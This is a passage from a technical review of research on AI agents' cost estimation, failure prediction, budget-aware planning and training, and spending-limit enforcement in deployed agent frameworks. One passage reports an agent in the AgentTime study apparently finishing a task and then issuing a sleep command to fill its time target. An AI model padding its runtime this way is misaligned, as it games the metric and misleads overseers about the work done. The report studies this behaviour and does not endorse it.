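| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 |

Warehouse accounts for the largest savings and for 97% of the false alarms. It has no natural definition of success, so Lin and colleagues set a cash target and resource limits for each recorded run so that half of the runs would fail. This is a reasonable way to test a model's judgement, but the savings would be smaller in a business where most plans succeed.

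The false-alarm rates for Warehouse also look too low. The published rate for GPT-5.2 is 13.8% (176 of 1,279 checks), but that total appears to include checks on the half of the runs that could not succeed. Among checks on runs that could succeed, the rate would be about 28%.

The SWE-bench results are more encouraging. The rule would have stopped 44 of the 125 failed runs with no false alarms. However, the test covered a sample of 512 points per model instead of every turn. SWE-bench runs are long, so a rule that checks every turn has many more chances to be wrong. If each check had a 3% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 20 checks would stop 46% of the runs that were going to succeed.

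These results all come from replaying finished runs. The agents never saw their own estimates, so the study does not show whether an agent that regularly estimated its costs would search less, change its plan or give up sooner.

### Recognising a hard task or a failing run

A model can predict failure well just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two issues from Django, a web framework. An agent solved one issue in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. Given a random failed run and a random successful run from these 20, a predictor that uses only the two success rates ranks the failed run as riskier 90% of the time, counting ties as half. It does no better than chance when both runs are attempts at the same issue.

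This percentage is called AUROC, and researchers usually calculate it over runs of many different tasks. Published predictors often score between 0.85 and 0.94. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same agent, monitors based on the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. They estimate that early stopping becomes worthwhile at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

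Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same in 147,002 recorded coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, none of their predictors could predict which attempts at an issue would succeed, although 88% of the agents in the largest dataset had already run tests. The two studies share an author and one dataset, so they are not fully independent, but *Continue or Restart?* covers four combinations of model and scaffold.

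They also replayed a policy of stopping unpromising runs and restarting with the remaining budget. Letting the first run continue solved more issues with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 configurations and tied in seven. With SWE-agent and a cap of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of the issues, while restarting solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens on average. A new attempt has to explore the code again with 20,000 fewer tokens.

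*BAGEN* has the same ambiguity, because it scores predictions across different tasks. On SWE-bench, the models may have been recognising hard issues rather than runs that had gone wrong. Stopping runs on hard issues still saves money, but filtering out those issues before the run would save more. Sokoban is probably different, since a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out and the failure is visible on the board. Srinivasan and colleagues used simple statistical models and a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so a stronger model reading its own run might notice more than their predictors did.

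Stopping a run early looks better if the next attempt can reuse its work. The system in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) predicts failure during a run and starts a new attempt that keeps the agent's edits to the code. It saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens at a setting meant to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Srinivasan and colleagues report that a more aggressive setting raised the share of issues one model solved from 66.6% to 71.8% when the system kept the edits, but only to 66.8% when it discarded them.

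Successful runs contain waste too. *Termination Lag* (2026) finds that coding agents keep working after their repair is correct. To avoid this waste, an agent or its scaffold would have to recognise that the repair is correct, since predicting failure only helps with runs that fail.

### Training a model to estimate

Lin and colleagues also tried to train better estimators. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and a simple one-box version of Sokoban. The model first learned from examples with the correct answer (supervised fine-tuning). It then produced its own answers and received a higher reward for narrow ranges that contained the true cost (reinforcement learning).

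The model quickly learned to judge whether a puzzle was still solvable within the budget. Its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90% after the first stage alone. Half of the test cases were solvable, so guessing would score 50%, well above the model's original accuracy. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the ability and needed to learn to express it.

Predicting token use was harder. The share of predicted ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages, and the middle of the range was typically off by 28%. Teaching the model to give wider ranges raised that share to 90% or more, but the ranges were then too wide to be informative, extending 1,000 tokens either side of the estimate in a task with a total budget of 2,500.

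The second stage failed without the first because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned it a small, reliable reward.

The 47% figure applies to one model on one puzzle. With the same training method, coverage reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for money on Warehouse. But it was 0% on SWE-bench, the closest of the four to the work people pay coding agents to do, and 0% for two other small models on Sokoban.

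The estimators also transferred poorly, keeping only 17% to 36% of their reward when tested on a task they weren't trained on. One trained on Search-R1 and tested on Sokoban kept 35%, but none of its predicted ranges contained the true cost, so the remaining reward must have come from recognising impossible cases. This training only teaches a model to estimate costs, not to act within a budget.

### Forecasts from past runs

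A model outside the agent can also forecast what a task will cost. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to do this, using records of earlier runs. It makes no calls to a language model and takes about 33 milliseconds of computing time per run.

It forecasts the tokens the provider will bill for, including the history that the agent sends again. The method divides the rest of a run into segments and estimates three things for each one: how many calls it will contain, how much it will add to the history, and what it will cost beyond rereading the history it started with. When two segments follow each other, the cost of the second depends on what the first left behind:

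**extra cost = text added by the first segment × calls in the second segment**

If the next few calls add 10,000 tokens to the history and the agent then makes 20 more calls, those tokens are resent each time and add 200,000 input tokens to the total. An agent that doesn't account for this will badly underestimate its token use, which may be why the agents studied by Bai and colleagues were least accurate when predicting input tokens.

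Before a run started, *TokenCast* was no better than the alternatives. Across four benchmarks and six models, its average error was 2.2% higher than that of the best competing method for each combination. Once the run was under way, its error was 27.8% lower. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the average errors in tokens were:

| Time of forecast | *TokenCast* | Agent's own prediction |
|---|---|---|
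| Before the run | 144,000 | 152,000 |
| During the run | 80,000 | 126,000 |

Ouyang and colleagues also asked both forecasters for ranges that should contain the actual token count 90% of the time. Before the run, *TokenCast*'s ranges contained it 82% of the time and the agents' own ranges 53%. But *TokenCast*'s ranges averaged about 750,000 tokens wide, more than twice as wide as the agents'. Much of the agents' error came from giving ranges that were too narrow, given what anyone could know at that point.

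In a replay of 288 GPT-5.4 runs, using the forecasts to decide when to stop saved 21.3% of tokens compared with a fixed budget, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. A run can reach its end without solving the issue, so stopping this way might still have reduced the number of issues solved.

The forecaster needs records from similar work. On new kinds of task, its error during a run was 47% higher than the agent's. After it had learned from 20 tasks of the new kind, its error was 15% lower than the agent's. A company that has run an agent on a few dozen similar jobs could probably get better estimates from its logs than from the agent.

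### Estimating time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that three newer models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, usually overestimated how long they would take on tasks ranging from exam questions to research projects. These models may still underestimate how many tokens they will use, since a run's duration also depends on the speed of the model and its tools.

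The agents could check a clock, and some managed their time well enough to work for about as long as instructed. Astra's running time typically differed from the request by a factor of 1.2, and Fable's by a factor of 2.9. When the researchers removed the time information from the record of a finished run, Sol's and Astra's errors in estimating how long it had taken more than doubled. The agents had apparently been reading the time from the record rather than sensing it. A running token count could similarly help them track past spending, but they would still have to estimate how much work remained.

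Keeping to a target does not guarantee useful work either. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish the task and then issued a sleep command.

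## Planning and training to stay within a budget

Agents estimate their own costs poorly, and showing them a budget has had mixed results. Some researchers have therefore moved budgeting to a planner outside the model, and others have trained the model to respond to a budget. Such methods can do three separate things: keep the agent from exceeding its limit, help it solve more tasks within that limit, and reduce spending on easy tasks. An enforced cap already does the first, so the case for a more complicated method depends on the other two.

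### Tool choice as a knapsack problem

In the knapsack problem, a hiker packs the most valuable set of items into a bag that can hold only so much weight. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Budget-Constrained Tool Learning with Planning*, treat tool calls as the items and their prices as the weights. Their method, BTP, makes a plan before the agent calls anything. From records of past runs, it estimates how often each tool returned something useful, giving more weight to past questions that resemble the new one. The same records set a maximum number of calls per tool. BTP then looks for the plan with:

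**the highest total of (calls to tool *i* × expected value of tool *i*), at a total price within the budget**

Suppose the budget is 7 and the agent may call each tool once:

| Tool | Price | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 0.35 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 |

All three together cost 9, which is too much. The best plan is A and B, which cost exactly 7 and are worth 0.85, compared with 0.70 for A and C and 0.55 for B and C.

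With many tools there are too many combinations to check one by one. BTP uses dynamic programming, which adds the tools one at a time and records the best total value for every possible budget:

| Tools considered | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 | Budget 5 | Budget 6 | Budget 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
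| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Each entry is the better of two options: leaving out the new tool, or buying it and using the best plan already found for the remaining budget. The column for a budget of 5 shows why buying the tool with the highest value per unit of price first can give a worse result. That tool is A, but buying it leaves one unit, which is too little for another tool, and B and C together are worth slightly more than A.

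During the run, the scaffold removes each tool once the agent has made all its planned calls to that tool, so the agent cannot go over budget. It also bans any tool that has just returned an unhelpful result.

Zheng and colleagues tested BTP with ChatGPT on 1,100 requests from ToolBench, a benchmark of online tools. They gave every tool a random price from 1 to 10 and set a budget of 20. DFSDT and ToT-DFS are agents that search through alternative sequences of tool calls and backtrack when one fails.

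| Agent | Solved within budget, without → with BTP | Average cost, without → with BTP |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 34.1% → 43.7% | 15.4 → 6.9 |
| DFSDT | 28.8% → 64.5% | 78.3 → 9.2 |
| ToT-DFS | 10.2% → 64.1% | 51.4 → 10.8 |

The alternative of adding the prices and remaining budget to DFSDT's instructions raised its success rate by only 0.2 points. The agent still spent 73.3 on average, nearly four times its budget.

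This comparison favors the planner because the other agents were not stopped at 20, and every solution that cost more counted as a failure. The INTENT study described next gave DFSDT an enforced cap and compared it with BTP on 765 tasks. With GPT-4.1 mini, BTP solved 46.4% and the capped agent solved 44.9%; with GPT-5 nano, the figures were 57.7% and 57.2%. Differences that small could be chance. BTP keeps agents within a limit, but there is little evidence that agents solve more tasks with its plans than with a cap alone. One likely reason is that the formula adds up the values of calls as if they were independent, when a call is often useful only if an earlier one has worked.

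### Checking each call against the rest of the plan

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* introduces INTENT, which plans again during the run. Whenever the agent proposes a call, INTENT intercepts it and does the following:

1. A small model simulates a satisfactory result for the call, and the agent continues from there until it reaches an answer. This reveals which calls the agent would make if everything worked.
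2. A classifier estimates each call's chance of giving the agent what it wants.
3. INTENT divides each call's price by that chance and adds up the results.
4. If the call is affordable and the adjusted total fits the remaining budget, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives the list of planned calls with their chances of success and has to think again.

The test in the last step is:

**γ × Σ (price of call *k* ÷ chance that call *k* works) ≤ remaining budget**

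Dividing by the chance of success accounts for retries, as in cost-of-pass. This overestimates the cost if the agent learns from a failure or gives up, so the researchers set γ to 0.5 to compensate.

In one reported run, a user wanted several financial figures for Google, and the budget was 50 units. The agent could see prices and its remaining budget. It bought a cash flow report for 38 units, noted that it had 12 left, and then bought a balance sheet for 23, which brought its spending to 61 units, 11 over budget.

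Under INTENT, the agent also tried to buy the report for 38 first. The classifier gave that call a 35% chance of working, for an expected cost of about 109, and the next planned call added 11. That makes about 120 in total, and half of that is more than 50, so INTENT blocked the purchase. It also blocked a similar report that cost 7 but had a 2% chance of working. The agent then found one for 9, bought two more reports and finished at 43. The example is better evidence about spending than about answer quality, because the agent calculated Google's current liabilities by subtracting shareholders' equity from total liabilities, which is not valid.

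Each of the 765 tasks in the full test had 20 tools with random prices from 5 to 50 and a budget of 50, so two calls at the average price would exceed the budget. "Solved" means solved within the budget, and the last column compares each method's token use with that of an agent without price information.

| Method | Stayed within budget (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 nano) | Solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
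| No price information | 34.5%, 24.7% | 19.1%, 18.1% | 1.0×, 1.0× |
| Prices and spending shown | 67.2%, 87.6% | 30.9%, 48.5% | 0.6×, 0.8× |
| DFSDT with a cap | 100%, 100% | 44.9%, 57.2% | 1.1×, 1.1× |
| BTP | 100%, 100% | 46.4%, 57.7% | 0.8×, 0.9× |
| BATS | 100%, 100% | 53.0%, 52.8% | 4.1×, 5.8× |
| INTENT | 100%, 100% | 63.8%, 76.0% | 1.7×, 2.4× |

Agents without price information went over budget on 65.5% of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 75.3% with GPT-5 nano. When agents saw their costs after every call, they still went over budget on 32.8% of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 12.4% with GPT-5 nano.

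Like every method that blocks unaffordable calls, INTENT never exceeds the budget. Its main advantage over the capped search is a solve rate about 19 points higher with either model, and it also spends less on tools (with GPT-4.1 mini, 24.9 units per task compared with 35.2). However, the budget covers only tool prices, and INTENT uses up to 2.4 times as many tokens as an unguided agent. The extra tokens are worthwhile if a tool call costs dollars, but not if it costs a tenth of a cent.

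Much simpler versions did nearly as well with GPT-4.1 mini. Replacing the classifier with each tool's past success rate lowered the share of tasks solved from 63.8% to 62.7%. Checking only the proposed call, without simulating the rest of the plan, lowered it to 60.2%. A developer with good logs could probably get most of the benefit by dividing each tool's price by its past success rate and refusing calls that look too expensive for the money left.

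### Shifting a search from exploring to finishing

INTENT checks one plan at a time. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT) for questions that need several searches. BAVT keeps many partial attempts open and uses the remaining budget to choose which one to continue.

Each point in the tree is a state of the research so far. After every search, the same language model scores how much that step helped, because models tend to be overconfident when they rate a whole attempt. If the score is high enough, the agent writes an answer. If the step helped but not enough, the agent continues in the same direction, and if it didn't help, the agent tries a different one.

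The program picks the next state to expand at random, using weights that depend on the share of the budget left:

**weight of a state = value^(1 ÷ share of budget left)**

The agent has separate budgets for searches and output tokens, and the formula uses whichever is closer to running out. Suppose one state has twice the value of another:

| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of choosing the better state |
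|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 25% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% |

Early on, the weaker state gets a third of the attempts, in case it leads to a good answer. Near the end, the program almost always continues the better one. If the searches or tokens run out before the agent has produced any answer, the program makes it answer from its best state.

Li and colleagues compared BAVT with parallel sampling, which runs independent attempts until the budget runs out, then takes the most common answer. The scores are averages over four question sets and count only answers that match the expected text exactly.

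| Model and method | 5 searches | 20 searches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, parallel sampling | 19.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BAVT | 33.8% | not given |
| Qwen3-30B, parallel sampling | 28.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, BAVT | 38.6% | not given |

With both models, BAVT did better with 5 searches than parallel sampling did with 20. Some of that advantage may come from the forced answer, because parallel sampling counts only attempts that finish, and few can finish within 5 searches.

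A further test with GPT-OSS-20B and 10 searches added the parts one at a time. Parallel sampling scored 26.8%, and a tree search that expanded states at random scored 21.5%. Adding the critic raised the tree search's score to 30.9%, and adding the budget exponent raised it to 38.8%. This is good evidence that a program can use the remaining budget well even when the model might not. But the test did not include a search with a fixed high exponent, which would favour the best state from the start, so part of the last gain could come from being greedier in general rather than from becoming greedier as the budget runs out.

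BAVT also comes with a proof that it will reach an answer, though not necessarily a correct one, with any chosen probability if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes that some path makes steady progress at every step. If that path needs *K* steps and the program has at least a probability *p* of choosing it each time, then for a failure probability of ε the number of expansions must be at least:

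**(*K* + √(2*K* ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε)) ÷ *p***

With four steps, a probability of one in ten and a 5% risk of failure, this comes to 149 expansions. The experiments allowed 5 to 20 searches, so we can infer little from the proof about how BAVT behaves at realistic budgets.

BAVT stays within its limits and solves more problems within them, but it does not save money on easy questions. After finding an answer, it generally keeps searching for a better one until the budget runs out.

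### Weighing the price of information against uncertainty

To use fewer resources on easy tasks, an agent has to know when more information is not worth the resources needed to get it. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) study this decision in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor below 1 for each exploratory step, instead of setting a hard limit.

Their simplest case is a puzzle in which one of several boxes contains a prize. Suppose there are two boxes, with a 70% chance that the prize is in the first. Opening a box to check reveals where the prize is but reduces its value to 80% of the original. Checking is then worth 0.80 and guessing 0.70, so checking is better. If checking reduced the value to 60%, guessing would be better.

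The rule used for more boxes is to guess when one box's probability exceeds the discount, and otherwise to check the likeliest box. With three boxes, this rule is not always best. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the discount is 0.6, guessing immediately earns 0.50 on average, while following the rule earns 0.48.

Qwen3-8B matched the rule on 94% of 100 three-box puzzles when its prompt included the probabilities, and on 23% when the prompt omitted them. The rule can't be applied without the probabilities, so the gap mainly shows that a small model can do the calculation once it has them. Qwen3-8B also had to reason before answering; when it had the probabilities but didn't reason, it matched the rule only 20% of the time.

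In real tasks, something has to supply those numbers. For factual questions, the model can answer from memory or search once, and searching pays if:

**discount × chance of being right after a search ≥ chance of being right from memory**

Searching before every question gave 57.8% accuracy. A discount of 0.5 halves the value of a correct answer found by searching, so a search is worthwhile only if the model's chance of answering correctly without one is below about 29%. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues used questions with known answers to correct the stated confidence, which cut the error to 3 points, and put the corrected estimate in the prompt.

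| Policy on 1,000 questions | Searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides with corrected estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The most accurate policy earns the lowest reward because the price of every search is deducted from it. Letting the model decide when to search achieves most of the available gain. The corrected estimates add only 0.01, which could be chance, but they make the model respond more strongly to the price, searching more when it is low and less when it is high.

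In the other test, the agent had to open data files and infer their format from the file names. It could check its guess first or run its code and see whether it worked. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model always checked first, even when running the code cost less. With predicted formats in its prompt, the trained model varied its approach according to the costs, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

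*Calibrate-Then-Act* therefore shows agents adjusting their spending to what information is worth. It does nothing to keep them under a limit.

### Training with rewards for staying within budget

Agents can learn from a cost in the reward. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford compared ten budget-based rewards on the same tasks. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two environments. In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code that operates simulated apps, for example to make a payment or edit a playlist. In BabyAI, it reads descriptions of a grid and moves through it to complete a mission.

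In AppWorld, the budget limits steps, generated tokens or API calls to the apps. One step is one block of code, however many API calls it contains. In BabyAI, the budget limits turns. The agent sees its total budget at the start and the remainder after every turn. Each model trains on one environment and one kind of budget, with six different budget amounts.

Untrained models did badly with the same information. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model solved 37% of the AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one solved 19%. The larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs.

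The rewards depend on whether the agent succeeded and on how much of its budget it spent. The one called Dual is:

**reward = success − ½ × overspend − penalty**

Success is 1 or 0. Overspend is the fraction by which the run exceeded its budget, capped at 1. The penalty applies to every run over budget. It starts at zero and rises, to at most 0.5, while more than 5% of the runs at that budget overspend. The table shows what this reward and four others give a run that uses half its budget and a run that exceeds its budget by half, with Dual's penalty at its maximum. The last column shows how far each reward fell short of the best one at each budget, averaged across budgets, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

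| Reward | Solved, half used | Solved, half over | Failed, half used | Failed, half over | Average gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 2.9 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.0 |

Training compares eight attempts at the same task with the same budget and makes those with higher rewards more likely. This explains some of the differences between the reward schemes. If all eight attempts fail and overspend, Gate gives them all zero reward, so the model learns nothing from them, while Dual still gives higher rewards to the attempts that overspent least.

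Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often, but they solved fewer tasks than those trained with Gate. Gate-Neg scores a success that exceeds the budget below a failure that stays within it, so an agent close to its limit may give up. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026), which trains a controller to manage another model's reasoning, describes the same incentive and counters it by also penalising wrong answers that leave budget unused.

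Stopping practice runs at the budget worked worse than letting them finish and penalising those that exceeded it. Stopping them led to an average gap of 7.6 points, more than twice Gate's. When a run that goes over budget is allowed to finish, the model can learn from what it did after the limit.

The ranking of the top rewards is unreliable because most results come from a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues repeated training for two rewards, scores varied by a few points for Sigmoid-Gate and by about ten for another reward at medium budgets. The 0.4-point difference between Dual and Gate is therefore too small to rank them, and Gate is far simpler.

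Agents given ordinary training saw the same budget information but were rewarded only for success. They did better than the untrained models, but often overspent and spent similar amounts whatever their budget. Agents trained with the better budget rewards stayed within budget more often and solved more tasks within it. Since both groups saw the same budget information, the improvement must come from making overspending affect the reward during training.

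The agents learned, in part, to do more in each step. With a budget of 10 steps, agents trained with three of the rewards made about 1.9 API calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 steps. Agents trained only for success made about one call per step at every budget. The prompt had recommended combining calls, which saves steps but doesn't reduce the number of calls.

The gains also held at budgets the agents had not been trained on. Lamb and colleagues trained the larger model on budgets of 10 to 29 steps and tested it on budgets of 4 to 36. They found similar gains on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a personal-assistant benchmark. For token budgets, the new amounts they tested were all within the training range.

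Agents trained with budget rewards and agents trained only for success both used more resources on hard tasks than on easy ones, so budget rewards are not needed for that. Budget rewards did make agents respond to the size of the stated budget, clearly for steps and tokens but only weakly for API calls. None of the rewards made agents stay within budget every time, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

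### Rewarding savings on easy questions

Four of the five rewards in the table pay the same for a success at half the budget as for one that uses all of it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, pay search agents for what they leave unspent, mainly on easy questions. Besides rewarding correct answers, their method, AnySearch, adds a bonus proportional to:

**share of budget unspent × economy compared with other correct attempts × share of attempts that were correct**

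A wrong answer earns no bonus. Economy is 1 for the correct attempt with the fewest searches and close to 0 for the one with the most. Suppose an agent answers correctly after 2 searches, fewer than in any other correct attempt, and leaves 60% of its budget of 5 unused. If 90% of the attempts at that question are correct, the bonus is 0.6 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.54 of its maximum. If only 10% are correct, it falls to 0.06. On hard questions, the agent therefore gains much more from answering correctly than from searching less.

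Training has two phases. In the first, the agent is shown at every turn how many searches it has used and how many remain, while its budget falls from 5 searches to 1. In the second, it is given only its total budget, as it will be in use. It can still count its past searches from the history, which is easy when there are at most five.

On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B and a budget of 6 searches, AnySearch was slightly more accurate than two other trained search agents and searched less. Dividing each agent's accuracy by its correct answers per search gives the average number of searches:

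| Agent | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| AnySearch | 39.8% | 1.1 |
| StepSearch | 38.8% | 1.4 |
| Search-R1 | 37.5% | 1.8 |

Across seven question sets with a budget of 5, AnySearch averaged 43.1%, StepSearch 40.3% and BATS 22.7%. The comparison is unfair to BATS because BATS relies on prompting and the model used here had no training for the task.

Training with the bonus raised a Qwen3-4B agent's score on another question set from 34.8% to 37.5% and cut its searches per question from about 1.5 to 1.1. When the bonus had the same weight for easy and hard questions, the agent still made 1.1 searches but scored only 35.4%. This fits the idea that a uniform reward for saving makes agents search too little on hard questions, though the difference in score is only about two points.

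Of all these methods, AnySearch provides the clearest evidence that an agent can learn to use less of its budget without losing accuracy. It also did well with budgets of 6 to 8 searches, above its training range. But it made only about one search when it could make six, so it was rarely near its limit, and those tests show little about how it would ration the last of its budget.

### When prices change

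The INTENT paper argues against relying on training, because tools change in price and quality, new ones appear, and retraining a large model each time would cost too much. When the researchers raised or lowered the prices of important tools by up to 50%, INTENT's success rate changed much less than that of agents that only saw the prices. INTENT also worked well after learning from a few thousand logged calls, so a developer could update it cheaply when new tools arrive.

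The trained agents adapt to a new budget without retraining, but neither Lamb and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested changes in price. In their experiments, every step, token or search counts as one unit, so the agent never has to choose between a cheap tool and an expensive one. Training also requires access to the model's weights, which customers of most commercial models don't have. For them, a check outside the model is the practical choice. Training suits a company that runs its own small model on one kind of task and can measure the task's resource use in a single unit.

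## Budget overruns and spending limits in deployed agents

Telling an agent its budget or training it to stay within one doesn't reliably prevent overruns, so deployed agents need limits in code. Those limits have often been faulty or missing. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogued 63 budget overruns from public bug reports and tested several tools for preventing them.

### The incident catalogue

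Khan, an independent researcher, selected agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' bug reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway" and kept 110 of 167 candidates. The 110 reports come from 21 projects and date from 2023 to April 2026.

Only 63 of the 110 cases are confirmed incidents, in which a user described an actual overrun. In another 28, the project's maintainers acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 are requests for budget features and five are borderline.

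Khan also sorted all 110 reports by cause. The largest group, 27 reports, involves retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that fails. Another 22 concern costs that users could not see properly, 13 concern prompts that grew out of control, and 11 involve agents that passed work to other agents. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the same reports often chose a different cause (the agreement score was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

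Some overruns came from a single request. In one report, an image encoded as text filled a prompt with 254,201 tokens. In another, an observer model running alongside the agent received up to 2 million tokens in one call.

The losses are mostly modest. The largest, about $2,150 reported by one user, makes up most of the catalogue's total. A Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the program was stuck in a loop compacting its own history. Khan extrapolates this to about $1,760 a month, but most users would probably notice before then.

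Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which a project prevented an overrun before it cost a user money. This is to be expected, because the cases come from bug reports, which people don't file when a spending limit works.

### What public reports leave out

Khan chose projects partly because they had reports of overspending, so the catalogue can show that the problem recurs but not how common it is. The sums are also hard to generalise from, because people rarely report a $2 loss and a company that loses $50,000 may prefer to settle privately with its provider. The catalogue also omits closed products such as Cursor.

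The yearly counts do not establish a trend either. Khan's reports rise from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but many more people were using agents by then.

As a check, Khan selected 20 agent projects by popularity alone and read 186 of their 3,461 bug reports. Twelve of the projects had at least one report that seemed to qualify, which makes it less likely that the problem is limited to a few badly built projects. But one person classified all the reports, often from just the title and first comment. Calculating how often the problem occurs would also require knowing how many runs went well.

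### Checking after a call or reserving before it

Suppose an agent has $0.10 left and its next call could cost up to $0.15. A program that checks spending after each call sends the request because the balance is still positive. If the call costs $0.15, the agent is already $0.05 over budget when the next check runs. A program that reserves money before each call compares the call's maximum cost with the balance and refuses the request.

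Refusing the call can stop an agent that has enough money to continue, as it would here if the call would have cost only $0.06. The program could instead ask for a shorter reply. If the prompt costs $0.05 and the other $0.10 covers up to 5,000 output tokens at $20 per million, limiting the reply to 2,500 tokens reduces the worst case from $0.15 to $0.10. The call can then go ahead, but the provider may cut the reply off before it is complete.

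A developer guide from OpenAI explains how to calculate the worst case:

**reservation = input tokens × highest input price + maximum output tokens × output price**

In its example, a support ticket has 1,200 input tokens, priced at up to $8 per million, and the reply has at most 250 tokens, priced at $20 per million. The program reserves $0.0146 before the call, then records the actual cost and releases the rest.

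Khan's default method sets the reservation by estimating tokens from the length of the text and adding a safety margin. The reservation averages 6.2 times the actual cost (the median is 2.5). Asking the provider to count the tokens first brings the ratio close to 1, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Khan warns that reservations can fail for reasoning models because some providers charge for hidden reasoning beyond the maximum output the developer set. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude's reasoning counts towards the maximum, so reserving for the full maximum should cover it.

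Both methods depend on the provider reporting usage correctly, and users of the Pydantic AI framework have filed four reports of missing or wrong figures. In a simulation by Khan, a provider reported only half of each call's cost, and two-thirds of the sessions went over budget without the program detecting it. Regularly comparing the records with the provider's bill would limit the overspending.

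### Several agents on one balance

If five agents share the last $0.10 of a budget and each starts a $0.15 call at the same time, checking the balance only after each call lets the group overspend by $0.65. Checking before each call does not help if all five read the balance before any of them records its spending.

Khan reproduced this with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, so the budget covered only two. Without coordination, all three agents saw enough money, made their calls and spent a total of 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials, though the trials were almost identical because Khan had turned off random variation in the model's output.

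The usual fix is a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. Each agent in the test tried to reserve 31 units, so the first reservation left only 29 and the program refused the other two. The group stayed within budget but finished only one of three calls. If the second agent had waited for the first call to finish, the balance would have been 37 units, enough for a second call.

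Dividing the budget in advance also prevents overspending, but can leave more of it unused. With 20 units each, none of the three agents could reserve 31, so none did any work. With a total budget of 100, each had 33 units and all three finished.

Khan's tool is a library for the Rust programming language that lets only one part of a program own a budget. If a developer tries to give the same budget to two agents, the program does not compile. Python code with correct locking kept to the budget just as well, so the library's advantage is that a developer cannot forget to add the lock.

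### A live comparison of enforcement tools

Khan then ran an agent prone to retry loops with a cap of $0.0054 and compared several tools. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are agent frameworks, and LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to model providers. The figures show average spending over ten runs as a share of the cap:

| Enforcement | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
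| LangGraph, limit on steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, limit on iterations | 80% | 1,395% | no run finished |
| AutoGen, limit on turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph, cost check after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM, cost check after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's library, reservation before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The first three tools limit how many steps an agent takes but not what each step costs, so a model that writes long outputs can spend many times the cap. Khan included them because developers use them to control costs. The checks after each call held spending much closer to the cap, exceeding it by at most the cost of one call.

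The 0% for Haiku came from an agent that did no work, because Khan's library blocked the first call in every run. The comparison measures spending, not tasks completed, so a tool that blocked every request would get a perfect score.

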